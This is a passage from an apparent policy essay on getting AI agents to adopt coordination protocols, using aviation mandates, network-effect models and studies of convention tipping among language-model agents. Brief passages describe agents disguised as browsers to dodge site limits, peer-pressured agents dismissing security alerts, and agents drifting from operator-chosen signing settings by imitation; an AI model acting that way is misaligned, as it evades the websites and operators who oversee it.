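Aircraft are registered, expensive and few enough to count, so regulators can estimate what share has ADS-B Out and find the owners of the rest. An operator of AI agents can start a thousand new ones in minutes and delete them an hour later. A count of agents would therefore be a poor measure of adoption, and a penalty tied to one agent's identity would have little effect if its operator could replace the agent without losing anything.

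Aviation deadlines give long notice largely because aircraft fly for decades, so owners have to fit new equipment to old airframes. A company that hosts an AI agent can update it for every user overnight, so a nine-year deadline would make no sense. But the company can undo adoption just as quickly by switching to an incompatible version or removing a feature that slows its agents down. Aviation systems are instead slow to change, as the outdated altitude limit in TCAS shows.

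Aviation mandates also followed conspicuous accidents. The NTSB spent a year investigating the Washington collision and published more than 19,000 pages of evidence. When two coding agents produce a merged program that looks plausible but is wrong, the error may surface months later, and its cause may never become public. If lawmakers wait for an AI accident comparable to the Cerritos collision, much smaller-scale damage might occur first.

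A private pilot who hits an airliner will almost certainly die, so private pilots have a strong personal reason to avoid collisions. Even so, they fought the 1988 transponder rule, and most of the general aviation aircraft expected to carry ADS-B Out still lacked it six months before the deadline. The operator of an AI agent, by contrast, may lose nothing when the agent overwrites a stranger's work. Signing a request or announcing an edit costs much less than refitting an aircraft, which should make adoption easier, but an operator who bears none of the harm may not spend even a small amount to prevent it.

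## Why adoption spreads, stalls or stops halfway

American regulators made transponders compulsory, but telephones, fax machines and social networks spread without being required by law. Whether a coordination protocol for AI agents can spread without a legal requirement depends largely on how the benefit of adopting it changes as others adopt it, which economists call a network effect.

### How a network can fail although most people want it

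In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, studied how to launch a communications service, such as video calling, that is useless to its first customer. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, credits Rohlfs's paper with laying the foundation for the literature on network effects.

In Rohlfs's simplest model, what people will pay is proportional to the share of the population they can call. Suppose that the most they would pay for a service that reached everyone ranges evenly from $0 to $1 a day. If a share *p* subscribes and the price is *c*, a person whose maximum is *w* subscribes when *w* × *p* is at least *c*. The share of people who want the service is therefore 1 − *c*/*p*. The network keeps its size when that share equals *p*, which gives

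*p* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*c*)) / 2

At a price of 16 cents, the two solutions are 20% and 80%. If 25% of people subscribe, 36% will want to. Once 36% subscribe, 56% will want to, and the service grows towards 80%. If 18% subscribe, only 11% will think the service is worth the price, and it loses customers until none remain. The critical mass is therefore 20%. Above 25 cents the service can't survive at any size, even though three quarters of people would pay more than that if everyone were connected. The other quarter would leave, making the service less useful and driving out more people.

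*Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994) instead defines critical mass as the smallest network that can last, given the industry's costs and structure. In Rohlfs's example that would be half the population, because no smaller network is stable at any price. The tipping share is more useful here because it is the level of adoption a protocol's backers have to reach.

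### A two-sided protocol ends with nobody or everybody

The same reasoning applies to the two kinds of protocol compared earlier using aviation's safety targets. Suppose an agent's expected loss from clashes is $1,000 a year when nobody participates, and adopting the protocol costs its operator $300 a year. If the $1,000 loss is one unit, adoption costs 0.3. Suppose also that agents meet at random, a clash costs both sides the same, and operators switch to whichever choice is cheaper for them.

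With a two-sided protocol, a non-participant loses 1 whatever the others do. A participant loses 0.04 if all the agents it meets are participants and 1 if none are, so at adoption share *p* it loses

0.04*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.96*p*

An agent's gain from participating is 0.96*p*, where *p* is the share of agents that have adopted the protocol. This exceeds the cost of 0.3 only when *p* is above 0.3/0.96, or about 31%. At 10% adoption, an operator pays $300 to save $96, so participants leave until no one uses the protocol. At 50%, it pays $300 to save $480, so others join, which raises the gain further until everyone has adopted. Each agent then loses 0.04 to clashes and pays 0.3 to participate, a total of 0.34 instead of the 1 it would lose if no one adopted.

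Such a protocol needs a push to get past 31% adoption, but the push can be temporary, because after that point operators have their own reason to stay.

### A one-sided protocol stops at about three quarters

A one-sided protocol cuts the risk in mixed meetings to 0.18 for both agents. A non-participant then loses 0.18*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.82*p*, and a participant loses 0.04*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) = 0.18 − 0.14*p*. The gain from participating is the difference:

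0.82 − 0.68*p*

The first operator to adopt pays $300 and saves $820, so adoption starts without help. But each new participant also protects the agents that haven't adopted, which leaves their operators less to gain by joining. The gain falls to $300, the cost of joining, when the share of adopters, *p*, reaches 0.52/0.68, or about 76%. Beyond that, an operator does better by free-riding.

| Adoption share | Gain from a two-sided protocol | Gain from a one-sided protocol |
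|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 31% | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 76% | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.14 |

To find the best level for everyone, add the average loss from clashes to the average spending on the protocol:

1 − 1.64*p* + 0.68*p*² + 0.3*p*

This total is lowest when 1.36*p* = 1.34, at an adoption share of about 98.5%. The best level is higher than 76% because each participant protects the agents it meets as much as itself, so one more adoption benefits the population twice as much as it benefits the adopting operator.

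Free-riding harms the agents themselves only slightly. At 76% adoption, each agent's combined loss from clashes and spending is 0.37, compared with 0.34 at the best level of adoption. But there are more than three times as many clashes (a relative risk of 0.14 instead of 0.044). If clashes also hurt outsiders, such as the customers of a shop whose software breaks, the shortfall in adoption is much more serious than it appears from the agents' losses alone.

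At 98.5% adoption, participating saves an operator only 0.15, half of what it costs. Something has to make up the other half for as long as the protocol is in use, or adoption will fall back to 76%.

### Protection that leaks to non-participants

These two protocols differ only in *r*₁, the risk ratio in a mixed meeting. The first participant to adopt gains 1 − *r*₁ and the last gains *r*₁ − 0.04. If *r*₁ is between 0.34 and 0.70, both gains exceed 0.3, so adoption starts and completes by itself. A protocol that halves the risk in mixed meetings would therefore end with a relative risk of 0.04, while adoption of the more protective protocol, which cuts that risk by 82%, would stop partway and leave a relative risk of 0.14.

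This is a poor reason to weaken a protocol on purpose, because the weaker one is less safe until adoption is well advanced. Adoption stalls because non-participants are protected without adopting, and a designer may be able to reduce that protection without exposing participants. Suppose a repository resolves conflicting edits by rejecting the non-participant's. In mixed meetings, the participant still loses 0.18, but the non-participant loses 0.5. The gain becomes 0.82 − 0.36*p*, which stays above 0.3 even at full adoption. This doesn't work in aviation, because a collision is equally bad for both aircraft.

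### Operators with different costs

A company that hosts a million agents can set up signing keys once for all of them, while a hobbyist has to do the same work for one agent. Such differences in work per agent can remove a critical mass or create a new one.

Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 0.6, so the average is still 0.3. Under the two-sided protocol, the share of operators whose gain covers their cost is 0.96*p*/0.6 = 1.6*p*. This is always more than *p*, so even a tiny group of participants attracts others until everyone has joined. If costs range only from 0.2 to 0.4, adoption again needs a critical mass, this time of 26%.

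Adoption can also stop halfway. If 40% of operators have a cost of 0.1 and the rest have a cost of 0.5, the low-cost group adopts once about 10% of agents participate. Adoption then reaches 40%, where the gain of 0.38 is too small for the others to join. They would also come out ahead at full adoption, where the gain is 0.96, but they won't adopt until someone pushes adoption past 52%. A protocol that spread quickly among large companies and then stopped could be in this position, and its early growth would be little evidence of whether it could reach full adoption without help.

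When costs vary between agents from 0 to 0.6, adoption of the one-sided protocol settles at 64% instead of 76%. The best level also falls, to 84%, because the agents with the highest costs aren't worth equipping.

### What operators expect others to do

In the models above, operators respond to current adoption. If switching is expensive, they also have to guess how many others will adopt later. In Katz and Shapiro's model, from *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), consumers choose a product before they know how many others will buy it. The model can have several outcomes in which consumers' expectations come true. For example, if consumers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

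With the two-sided protocol, all operators adopt if they all expect more than 31% of agents to participate, and none adopt if they all expect less. Apart from the threshold itself, the only expectations that prove correct are that no agents will participate or that all of them will. A public commitment by a large company could therefore change the outcome before any agent changes its behavior, if others believe the commitment.

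Expectations can also keep users on an old standard. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of a shared standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when firms have incomplete information. They call this excess inertia. It does not occur when firms want the same thing and know everything relevant about each other.

Adoption can stall even when every operator wants the new protocol, if none knows that the others want it too. Suppose two operators use an old protocol. Each would gain $5 if both moved to a new one and lose $4 if it moved alone. If each knows this about the other, the first can move safely, because the second will then gain by following. If neither knows whether the other wants the new protocol, an operator can expect to gain by moving first only if it puts the chance that the other will follow at more than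 four in nine. If both put it at one in three, both stay, although both would be better off moving. They could solve this problem by telling each other what they want, because neither has a reason to lie. Their statements would be less reliable if one of them preferred the old protocol and hoped to delay the change.

Expectations matter more when a choice is harder to reverse. Schmalensee notes that Rohlfs's customers rented their equipment and could cancel at little cost, so they didn't need to predict the future. Most later research dealt with lasting purchases, such as video recorders. Schmalensee thinks internet services are closer to Rohlfs's case because people can leave easily or use several at once. He cites Facebook, which overtook MySpace despite MySpace's early lead.

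An operator can switch off an AI agent protocol overnight, but it may have spent months fitting the protocol into its security systems and persuading partners to accept it. Being easy to switch off also makes adoption fragile. If a bug or a scare cuts a two-sided protocol's adoption from 40% to 25%, the model has no mechanism that would restore it.

### Rival standards

Competition among protocols, such as the rival schemes for agent identity, can improve them, but it also divides their users. If half of all agents adopt a two-sided protocol but split evenly between two incompatible versions, each adopter can coordinate with only a quarter of the agents it meets. It gains 0.24, which is less than the cost, so both protocols lose users. If the same agents all used one protocol, each would gain 0.48, enough for the protocol to spread to everyone.

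If everyone adopts one of the two protocols, again evenly split, both can survive, but half of all meetings are unprotected. An operator could then add the other protocol, at a further cost of 0.3 and a further gain of 0.48. As more operators support both, the rest gain less from doing the same, because they can already reach the agents that support both. If the two camps stay equal, adoption settles with about 38% of agents supporting both and about a fifth of all meetings still unprotected.

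A translator between the protocols, like the ground stations that link the two American ADS-B frequencies, would be better if it could carry everything that matters. But owners of large networks may not want one. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. If one network has 60% of agents and another has 20%, linking them quadruples the number of agents that members of the small network can reach, but adds only a third for members of the large one. The large firm also loses its advantage in reach, which is the main reason for customers to choose it.

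*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) describes two ways an industry can settle on a single standard. The parties can negotiate before anyone makes an irreversible choice, as standards committees do, or one party can commit itself without consulting the rest, and the others follow. The engineers drafting Web Bot Auth at the IETF are taking the first route. A content delivery network would be taking the second if it began admitting only agents that sign their requests. It might get results sooner, but it would be choosing the standard for everyone else. If two such networks imposed different standards at the same time, they would create the split that committees are meant to prevent.

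### Groups that adopt together

A protocol doesn't need 31% of the world's agents to adopt it if its first users mostly interact with each other. Schmalensee describes two pairs of people, in which each person cares only about talking to their partner. If a phone service is cheap enough, it can settle with no customers, either pair, or all four people. Facebook took advantage of such groups by starting in universities, where people already had strong ties.

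Suppose the agents in one repository have 60% of their encounters with one another. If they all adopt a two-sided protocol, each gives up 0.3 to gain 0.58, even if no agent elsewhere adopts it. The repository's owner can ensure that they all adopt it by requiring the protocol for access.

The same closeness can stop the protocol from spreading further. If agents in a neighbouring repository have only 20% of their encounters with the first group, any one of them would gain just 0.19 by joining alone. That repository has to adopt as a group too. Adoption may therefore spread one whole community at a time, with long pauses in between, so a protocol's backers should look for agents that work in several communities.

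A large operator can bring many agents into a protocol at once. In the earlier example, two large operators had 40% and 30% of the traffic, and thirty small ones had 1% each. If both large operators adopt a two-sided protocol, their agents gain 0.48 and 0.55, counting only meetings between different operators. Each small operator would then gain 0.68 by joining, so an agreement between two companies is enough to bring in all the others. If the thirty small operators adopt without the large ones, each gains 0.28, which is slightly too little to sustain the protocol.

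### Proposals for jump-starting internet protocols

The secure internet routing protocols discussed earlier would protect almost everyone if all networks used them, but hardly any network gains by adopting them first. In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, Avramopoulos (2016) argues that engineers have worked too much on better technology and too little on ways for networks to adopt it together.

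In the stag hunt game, hunters can each catch a hare alone but need one another to catch a deer. In Avramopoulos's two-player version, each player earns 10 if both adopt a new protocol, loses 1 if it adopts alone, and gets 0 if it keeps the old protocol. This is the two-sided model with two players. It is stable for both to adopt or for both to keep the old protocol, because neither player gains by switching alone. Avramopoulos proposes two ways to get both players to adopt.

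**Insurance.** A third party offers each network a policy that pays slightly more than the cost of deployment if the effort fails. Suppose it pays 1.1 to a network that adopts alone. An insured network then earns 10 if the others adopt and 0.1 if they don't, so adopting always beats keeping the old protocol. Each network can work out that the others will adopt too, so none needs the policy. Avramopoulos shows that the availability of insurance may be enough to make everyone adopt without anyone buying it.

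In a conditional vote, each network can vote to adopt, and the votes become binding only if every network votes in favour. Any network that then fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as the cost of adopting. Voting is safe because a network never has to adopt alone. The vote can still fail, because a network that expects others not to vote has no reason to vote itself. Avramopoulos accepts that unanimity is unrealistic among thousands of networks and suggests that a large enough share would do. Kickstarter, a website that collects pledges for creative projects only if the total reaches a target, works similarly.

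For the two-sided protocol with a cost of 0.3, pledges could become binding once operators with 40% of all encounters had signed. Each signer would then gain 0.38 even if nobody else joined. A threshold of 31% would leave no margin if some signers failed to adopt the protocol.

Both proposals assume that someone can enforce commitments, measure what each participant spends and check afterwards whether it adopted the protocol. For AI agents, adoption is easy to check when the protocol uses signatures, which any website can verify. It is harder to check when the protocol requires agents to read one another's plans, since an agent can receive every message and ignore it. The insurer also risks having to pay all the policyholders at once if operators misjudge one another and adoption fails.

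Neither mechanism alone would solve the problem of the one-sided protocol. Operators might vote for universal adoption, because each bears a cost of 0.34 at full adoption, compared with 0.37 at the 76% resting point. But once everyone had adopted, each would save money by leaving, unlike in a stag hunt, so the commitment would have to bind them permanently.

*On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) links this to internet engineers' rule of thumb that a technology should benefit its earliest adopters. The one-sided protocol does very well by that standard, since its first user gains 0.82, while the two-sided protocol fails. But a benefit for early adopters ensures only that adoption starts.

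In the 2016 paper, Avramopoulos also doubts that regulation would work for internet protocols. Engineers would have to convince lawmakers in many countries, the lawmakers would have to agree with each other, enforcement would vary, and the process would start again with each new protocol. He suggests that contracts could bind networks across borders, or that internet providers could slow the traffic of those that break a pledge. The second would give the largest providers a good deal of power over the rest.

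### How conventions tip among language-model agents

Researchers have also looked for tipping points in populations of AI agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name without seeing the other's choice. Each earned 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its last few encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. Even so, groups of 24 agents settled on a single name out of ten, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

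The researchers then started from full agreement on one of two names and added committed agents that always used the other. The committed share needed to convert the population ranged from about 2%, or one agent in 48, in the most fragile case to 67% in the most robust. One model abandoned its less favoured name even without committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of 25%, and thresholds in theoretical models range from 10% to 40%.

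The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends heavily on which convention would replace it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured this threshold for every pair in several sets of words. In one DeepSeek population, 3% of agents could shift the group from one word to another, but the reverse took more than 63%. Some shifts happened spontaneously, while others were impossible for any committed group to bring about. A convention that withstands one rival may therefore give way to another.

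Whether adoption spreads also depends on which agents interact. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents. To reduce the number of model calls, they recorded how likely each of four language models was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then drew the agents' choices from those records. The table shows the median share of the population that had to be committed agents, placed at random, to overturn a convention.

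| Model | Preferred convention, everyone can meet | Preferred convention, four partners each | Less preferred convention, everyone can meet | Less preferred convention, four partners each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

In a naming game on a network where a few agents have far more connections than the rest, the median threshold for committed agents was 16% when they were placed at random, 3% when they held the best-connected positions and 35% when they held the least connected. But in routing security, recruiting the largest networks first hardly helped. Each match in the naming game is a success by itself, whereas a secure route needs every network along the path to take part.

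Fixed neighbourhoods also slowed agreement. When Passaro and colleagues kept reshuffling each agent's partners, populations typically reached consensus 14% faster, and 45% faster in the ten slowest cases. Small groups that have agreed among themselves hold out against everyone else, much like the repositories that have to adopt as a group.

Influence can depend on model strength as well as numbers. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed eight agents from each of three models of different strength and gave each model its own meaningless label. No agents were committed to a label or rewarded for agreeing. In all seven model families tested, the population most often settled on the strongest model's label. In two-way contests, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels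 won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to chance. Minegishi and colleagues think larger models win because they tend more strongly to repeat the majority view in their own memory, so they change their answers less.

#### Minorities that shift a group without converting it

Other experiments in 2026 found that minorities influenced other agents, but found no tipping point. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a persistent minority moved neutral agents' opinions further as it grew, and changed how they argued even more than what they concluded. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) raised the share of committed agents from 5% to 40%, and the majority's average opinion rose smoothly. The rise had to be smooth because the paper's rule for updating opinions can't produce a sudden jump.

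Stubborn agents can also prevent agreement. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of agents stubborn cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 90.7% to 16.7% for one small model, and the stubborn agents did not win the other agents over. The share fell less for two other models, from 91.4% to 70.4% and from 100% to 83.3%.

Some models respond mainly to a majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often an agent gave in to a wrong answer from some or all of its seven peers. Small models gave in 28% of the time when all seven were wrong, 25% when five were, and 3.5% when three were. Large models rarely gave in even when all seven were wrong, and did so less with each peer that switched away from the wrong answer.

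*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested whether a shift in a group's choices lasts after the agents pushing for it are gone. Twelve agents repeatedly decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and earned a reward for matching their partner. With two committed agents pushing for dismissal, the others chose it 61% of the time on average, and with five, 68%. When ordinary agents replaced the committed ones, the average returned to near its old level, whether the pressure had lasted 5 rounds or 30.

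In the naming game, by contrast, a brief push can permanently change the convention, because agents that have seen only one name keep using it. Magistrali and Shani's agents also had a reason to match, but they didn't respond to one another strongly enough to keep the new behaviour going. In a population like theirs, the effect lasts only as long as the pressure, as with support for a one-sided protocol.

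All these thresholds come from simplified games, and many of the models are old. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls simulations with language-model agents still unreliable and cites findings that such agents behave inconsistently. The thresholds also range from under 1% to 67%, which is another reason not to apply any one of them to a new population.

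### Agents that copy and companies that choose

These experiments are a poor guide to how companies choose protocols. An agent in the naming game can switch without penalty, remembers a handful of encounters and chooses again every round, whereas a company compares costs, reads its rivals' announcements, signs contracts and then switches thousands of agents at once. The 31% critical mass comes from an assumed cost of 0.3, and at a cost of 0.1 it would be about 10%. The naming-game thresholds depend on how language models react to recent examples, so it would be a coincidence if both methods gave 25%.

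Copying matters more for the choices that operators leave to their agents. Operators may agree on a protocol for announcing edits but not on how to describe a task or which agent goes first when two have equal priority. Agents could develop conventions for these choices by copying each other, perhaps within hours, without anyone deciding on them. Passaro and colleagues' results suggest that a few well-connected agents could strongly influence which conventions spread, and Minegishi and colleagues' results suggest the same of the strongest models. An operator that tests its agents in isolation would not see these effects.

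The two processes interact when agents negotiate which protocol to use, as some designs allow. Agents that keep meeting others that prefer unsigned messages might come to prefer unsigned messages too, even though their operators had chosen signatures. The non-negotiable security minimum described earlier would prevent this. Operators could then let their agents settle other conventions by imitation, and check from time to time which ones the agents have picked up.

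## Incentives that work without a legal duty

Agents may pick up small conventions by copying, but an operator usually adopts a protocol only if the benefit to the operator exceeds the cost. In the earlier example, where clashes cost an agent $1,000 a year and participating costs $300, the two-sided protocol needs an outside reward only until about 31% of agents have joined. The one-sided protocol needs a reward permanently, so that reward has to cost little to maintain.

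### Serving participants first

A website or repository can give participants priority whenever agents queue. Suppose 100 agents are waiting and the site serves one per second. If ten are participants and go first, they finish after 5.5 seconds on average and the others after 55.5. If 90 are participants, the averages are 45.5 and 95.5 seconds. The advantage is 50 seconds either way, so it doesn't shrink as more agents join. The site also needs almost no extra resources to offer it, because participants are served sooner by making non-participants wait longer.

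*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore et al., 2026) proposes that sites limit the request rate of agents that identify themselves instead of blocking them all. Content networks such as Akamai could offer this because they already separate signed requests from the rest. The paper's form of identification also names the person the agent represents, so users would give up more privacy than under Web Bot Auth.

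Many sites refuse agents that declare themselves without proof, so an operator that already declares its agent honestly gains from signing as soon as sites admit signed agents. An operator whose agent passes for a browser gains only if signed agents get something browsers don't, such as faster access. For example, a shop could limit every unsigned visitor to 30 pages in five minutes, which few people would exceed, without having to detect which visitors are disguised agents. A disguised agent comparing 600 products would then need over an hour and a half, while a signed agent allowed ten pages a second would need one minute.

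### "Best equipped, best served"

People in American aviation have discussed the same idea since January 2009, when the FAA proposed replacing "first-come, first-served" with "best-equipped, best-served", which would give aircraft with newer equipment priority from air traffic control. The transport department's inspector general told Congress that this would be "a significant change", according to AIN's *NextGen’s ‘Best-Equipped, Best-Served’ Flawed* (2009).

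The FAA's *Operational Incentives* (2013) explains that some equipment brings few benefits until a critical mass, meaning most aircraft at an airport, can use it. For example, 43% of aircraft nationwide had the equipment for one kind of precise curved approach, but only 26% had approval to fly it. An FAA working group distinguished four kinds of preference by who loses from them. The last column gives possible equivalents for AI agents.

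| Preference | Effect on unequipped aircraft | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interfering | None | A separate, faster interface for signed agents |
| Operational-positive | Worse service, but airspace users gain overall | Rejecting unannounced edits where this saves more work than it wastes |
| Societal-positive | Worse service and a net loss to airspace users, but a gain to society | Slowing unsigned orders to protect cardholders from fraud |
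| Transitional | Worse service now, to speed up adoption | Queue priority meant only to get agents to sign |

The FAA was slow to put this into practice. It presented ten possible schemes in 2012 and chose five. By September 2013 it had dropped one at San Francisco, where the terrain was difficult and the benefit small. Another, for routes off the East Coast, was waiting for a new computer system in New York. A third let equipped aircraft change altitude more easily over the ocean, and controllers in the Oakland region were receiving about 15 requests a month. Nav Canada, which runs Canadian air traffic control, was already giving priority to aircraft with ADS-B while the FAA was still modelling the policy (General Aviation News, 2013).

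Flying attributes the difficulties partly to controllers' workload. In December 2024, nearly 16 years after the first proposal, the FAA (2024) was still asking an advisory committee whether the idea was feasible and what the aviation community would accept. The policy would be much easier to apply on a website, because software can sort a queue by signature without adding to anyone's workload. The website's operator would still have to answer the complaint that the policy is unfair to people whose agents can't sign.

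The promise of better service also did little to get operators to install ADS-B In receivers. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA had expected the benefits to persuade them without a rule. An FAA advisory committee thought there was too much uncertainty to justify a mandate and recommended financial and operational incentives instead. Congress is now close to requiring the receivers.

### Right of way for aircraft that broadcast

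A proposed FAA rule goes further by changing who has to give way. Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, covers drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, such as delivery drones. The FAA says these drones would have "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), aircraft that don't broadcast would keep their priority when using an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

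The FAA chose this incentive after deciding that requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet would be too costly and burdensome, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. It plans to set requirements for a cheap portable device that pilots could carry solely to keep right of way over drones.

DroneXL (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal concerned right of way. Private pilots, owners of experimental aircraft and airline pilots' associations objected. Many older and recreational aircraft have no ADS-B Out, so their pilots would have to buy equipment or give way to delivery drones. The business aviation association, NBAA, supported the goal and recommended that all airspace users make themselves electronically visible, but it reported its members' concern about drones having priority over aircraft that do not.

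The pilots have a good case on safety. In a collision, the drone's operator loses a machine but the pilot may die, so pilots already have a strong reason to keep clear. But small drones are hard to see from a cockpit, and pilots can't give way to a drone they haven't seen. The rule would encourage pilots to broadcast partly by freeing drones from the duty to avoid those who don't. A code repository could apply the same principle more safely by giving announced edits priority over unannounced ones, since the loser would only have to redo some work.

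The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026 and sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July without publishing the text (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way when Ryan reported on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, so it is not known whether the final rule keeps drones' right of way despite the objections.

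### Paying early adopters

Cash works more directly, by lowering the cost of adoption. *Financial Incentives for NextGen Avionics* gives the standard economic argument for public money, which is that owners won't buy enough equipment that costs more than it is worth to them, even if its benefit to society exceeds the cost. A badly designed subsidy can encourage delay by excluding early adopters. Airport Technology reported that the FAA's $500 ADS-B rebate went only to owners who installed the equipment after the offer began.

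If money is short, it may be best to pay well-connected operators to adopt first. Kikuchi (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems*, studied how 17 of the world's largest banks adopted SWIFT gpi, a service for international payments. Banks at the centre of the network adopted earlier. The founding members were 29% of the banks but had 39% of the total influence on others' adoption, which in Kikuchi's model was enough to start a cascade of adoption. The sample is small, and the banks at the centre may have joined early because they had the most to gain. The study doesn't show that paying them would have brought in the rest.

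### A guarantee that may cost nothing

Avramopoulos's insurance for networks that adopt a protocol alone has a precedent. *Adoption externalities as public goods* (Dybvig and Spatt, 1983) proposed guaranteeing adopters a minimum number of fellow adopters. Dybvig's Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2022), compares this to deposit insurance. Depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to join a bank run, so the insurer may never have to pay. By contrast, the discount for early adopters that Rohlfs suggested in 1974 costs money even when it succeeds.

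Suppose 1,000 operators each run one agent and are considering the two-sided protocol. A foundation promises to pay the difference if a participant saves less than $310 in the first year. Participating costs $300, so each participant comes out at least $10 ahead whatever the others do.

| Operators that adopt | Each one's saving | Payment to each | Total cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $48 | $262 | $13,100 |
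| 160 | $154 | $156 | about $25,000 |
| 250 | $240 | $70 | $17,500 |
| 323 | $310 | $0 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $960 | $0 | $0 |

If operators believe the promise, they all adopt and the foundation pays nothing. If adoption stalls, the foundation owes at most about $25,000 for the year. Refunding the full $300 to the first 323 operators would cost about $97,000 even if the protocol succeeded.

The guarantee has to cover the whole loss. If the foundation pays at most $100 per operator, an operator that adopts alone still loses $200, and the protocol needs a critical mass of 21%. Dybvig describes a similar mistake in banking. When Continental Illinois failed, depositors without full insurance rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators then covered most of them anyway, so they bore the cost of full insurance but got only part of its benefit.

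The foundation also needs enough money for people to believe it can pay, and a way to check claims so that no one can register sham operators and collect $262 for each. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee 2012) cites Groupon and similar websites as examples of conditional money-back guarantees, but those sites can count exactly how many customers have signed up. Measuring how much a protocol has saved an operator is harder, so the foundation would probably base payments on the adoption share instead.

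The guarantee can't bring in the one-sided protocol's last quarter of agents, because it pays nothing once most others have joined.

### Defaults

With a subsidy, each operator has to decide whether to join, whereas a default takes effect unless someone changes it. Suppose 40% of agents run on one company's software under many different operators. If the company switches on the two-sided protocol for all of them, each remaining operator can save $384 by joining, which is more than the $300 cost, so hundreds of rebates are no longer needed.

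*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes how a cautious default revived Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), an internet protocol that had failed. ECN lets a router mark data to warn that a link is congested, so that the sender can slow down before data is lost. Both ends of a connection and the routers between them must support it. Engineers standardised ECN in 2001, but early use crashed some home routers, and firewalls began removing the marks or dropping the data.

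In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) when the other side requested it, without requesting it themselves. This carried almost no risk, because problems could arise only if someone had deliberately switched ECN on at the other end. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014. Use lagged behind support because most other devices still didn't request ECN and network operators had little reason to make their routers mark data, but by then it was much safer to start doing either.

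Agent developers could copy this approach by having coding agents answer intent messages by default without initiating any. The first operator to announce its agents' plans would then find many agents ready to respond. Answering is useful only if the agent also changes its own plans, which many agents in the coding experiments failed to do.

Defaults alone may not be enough if companies fear losing customers by moving first. Websites faced this problem with IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, because switching it on might break a site for some users, who could go to a competitor. On World IPv6 Day, competing companies switched it on together and planned to switch it off at the end of the day. Some found no problems and left it on. Thaler says this event and a later one succeeded partly because the organisers announced in advance how they would measure results and what they would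 do if something broke.

Financial incentives were less effective for IPv6. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, and regional address registries cut their fees, with little apparent effect. Deployment did not rise significantly until a few years after several regions had run out of IPv4 addresses. Thaler's general rule is that the benefits should exceed the costs for each party that has to change. A small payment is not enough to meet that condition if the party has no other reason to adopt.

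### Bundling and private requirements

A developer can give operators a reason to adopt the protocol by bundling it with something they want anyway. If the two-sided protocol comes with a debugging tool worth $250 a year to an operator, its net cost falls to $50 and its critical mass falls to about 5%. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, find that complements work best when they benefit early adopters. The debugging tool does, because it is useful even if no other agent participates.

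Benefits inside an organisation can also encourage adoption, but adoption may stop at the organisation's boundary. Ozment and Schechter contrast fax machines, which companies first bought to connect their own offices, with IPsec, a protocol for securing internet traffic. Companies used IPsec to connect staff to company networks, which did little to spread it elsewhere.

Companies can also make a protocol a condition of doing business. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check a site's identity. Merchants and banks adopted it widely, but in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for it, compared with 40 million registered .com names. A requirement can therefore succeed for one group without spreading to everyone else, although the count understates the value of HTTPS because the sites that took payments needed it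 most.

HTTPS later became normal across the web. In a newsletter, the company TinyFish argues that this happened because power over browsers was concentrated, especially in Google's Chrome, so site owners who didn't switch faced immediate consequences. TinyFish doubts that the same can happen where no single company has such control.

### What gateways can demand

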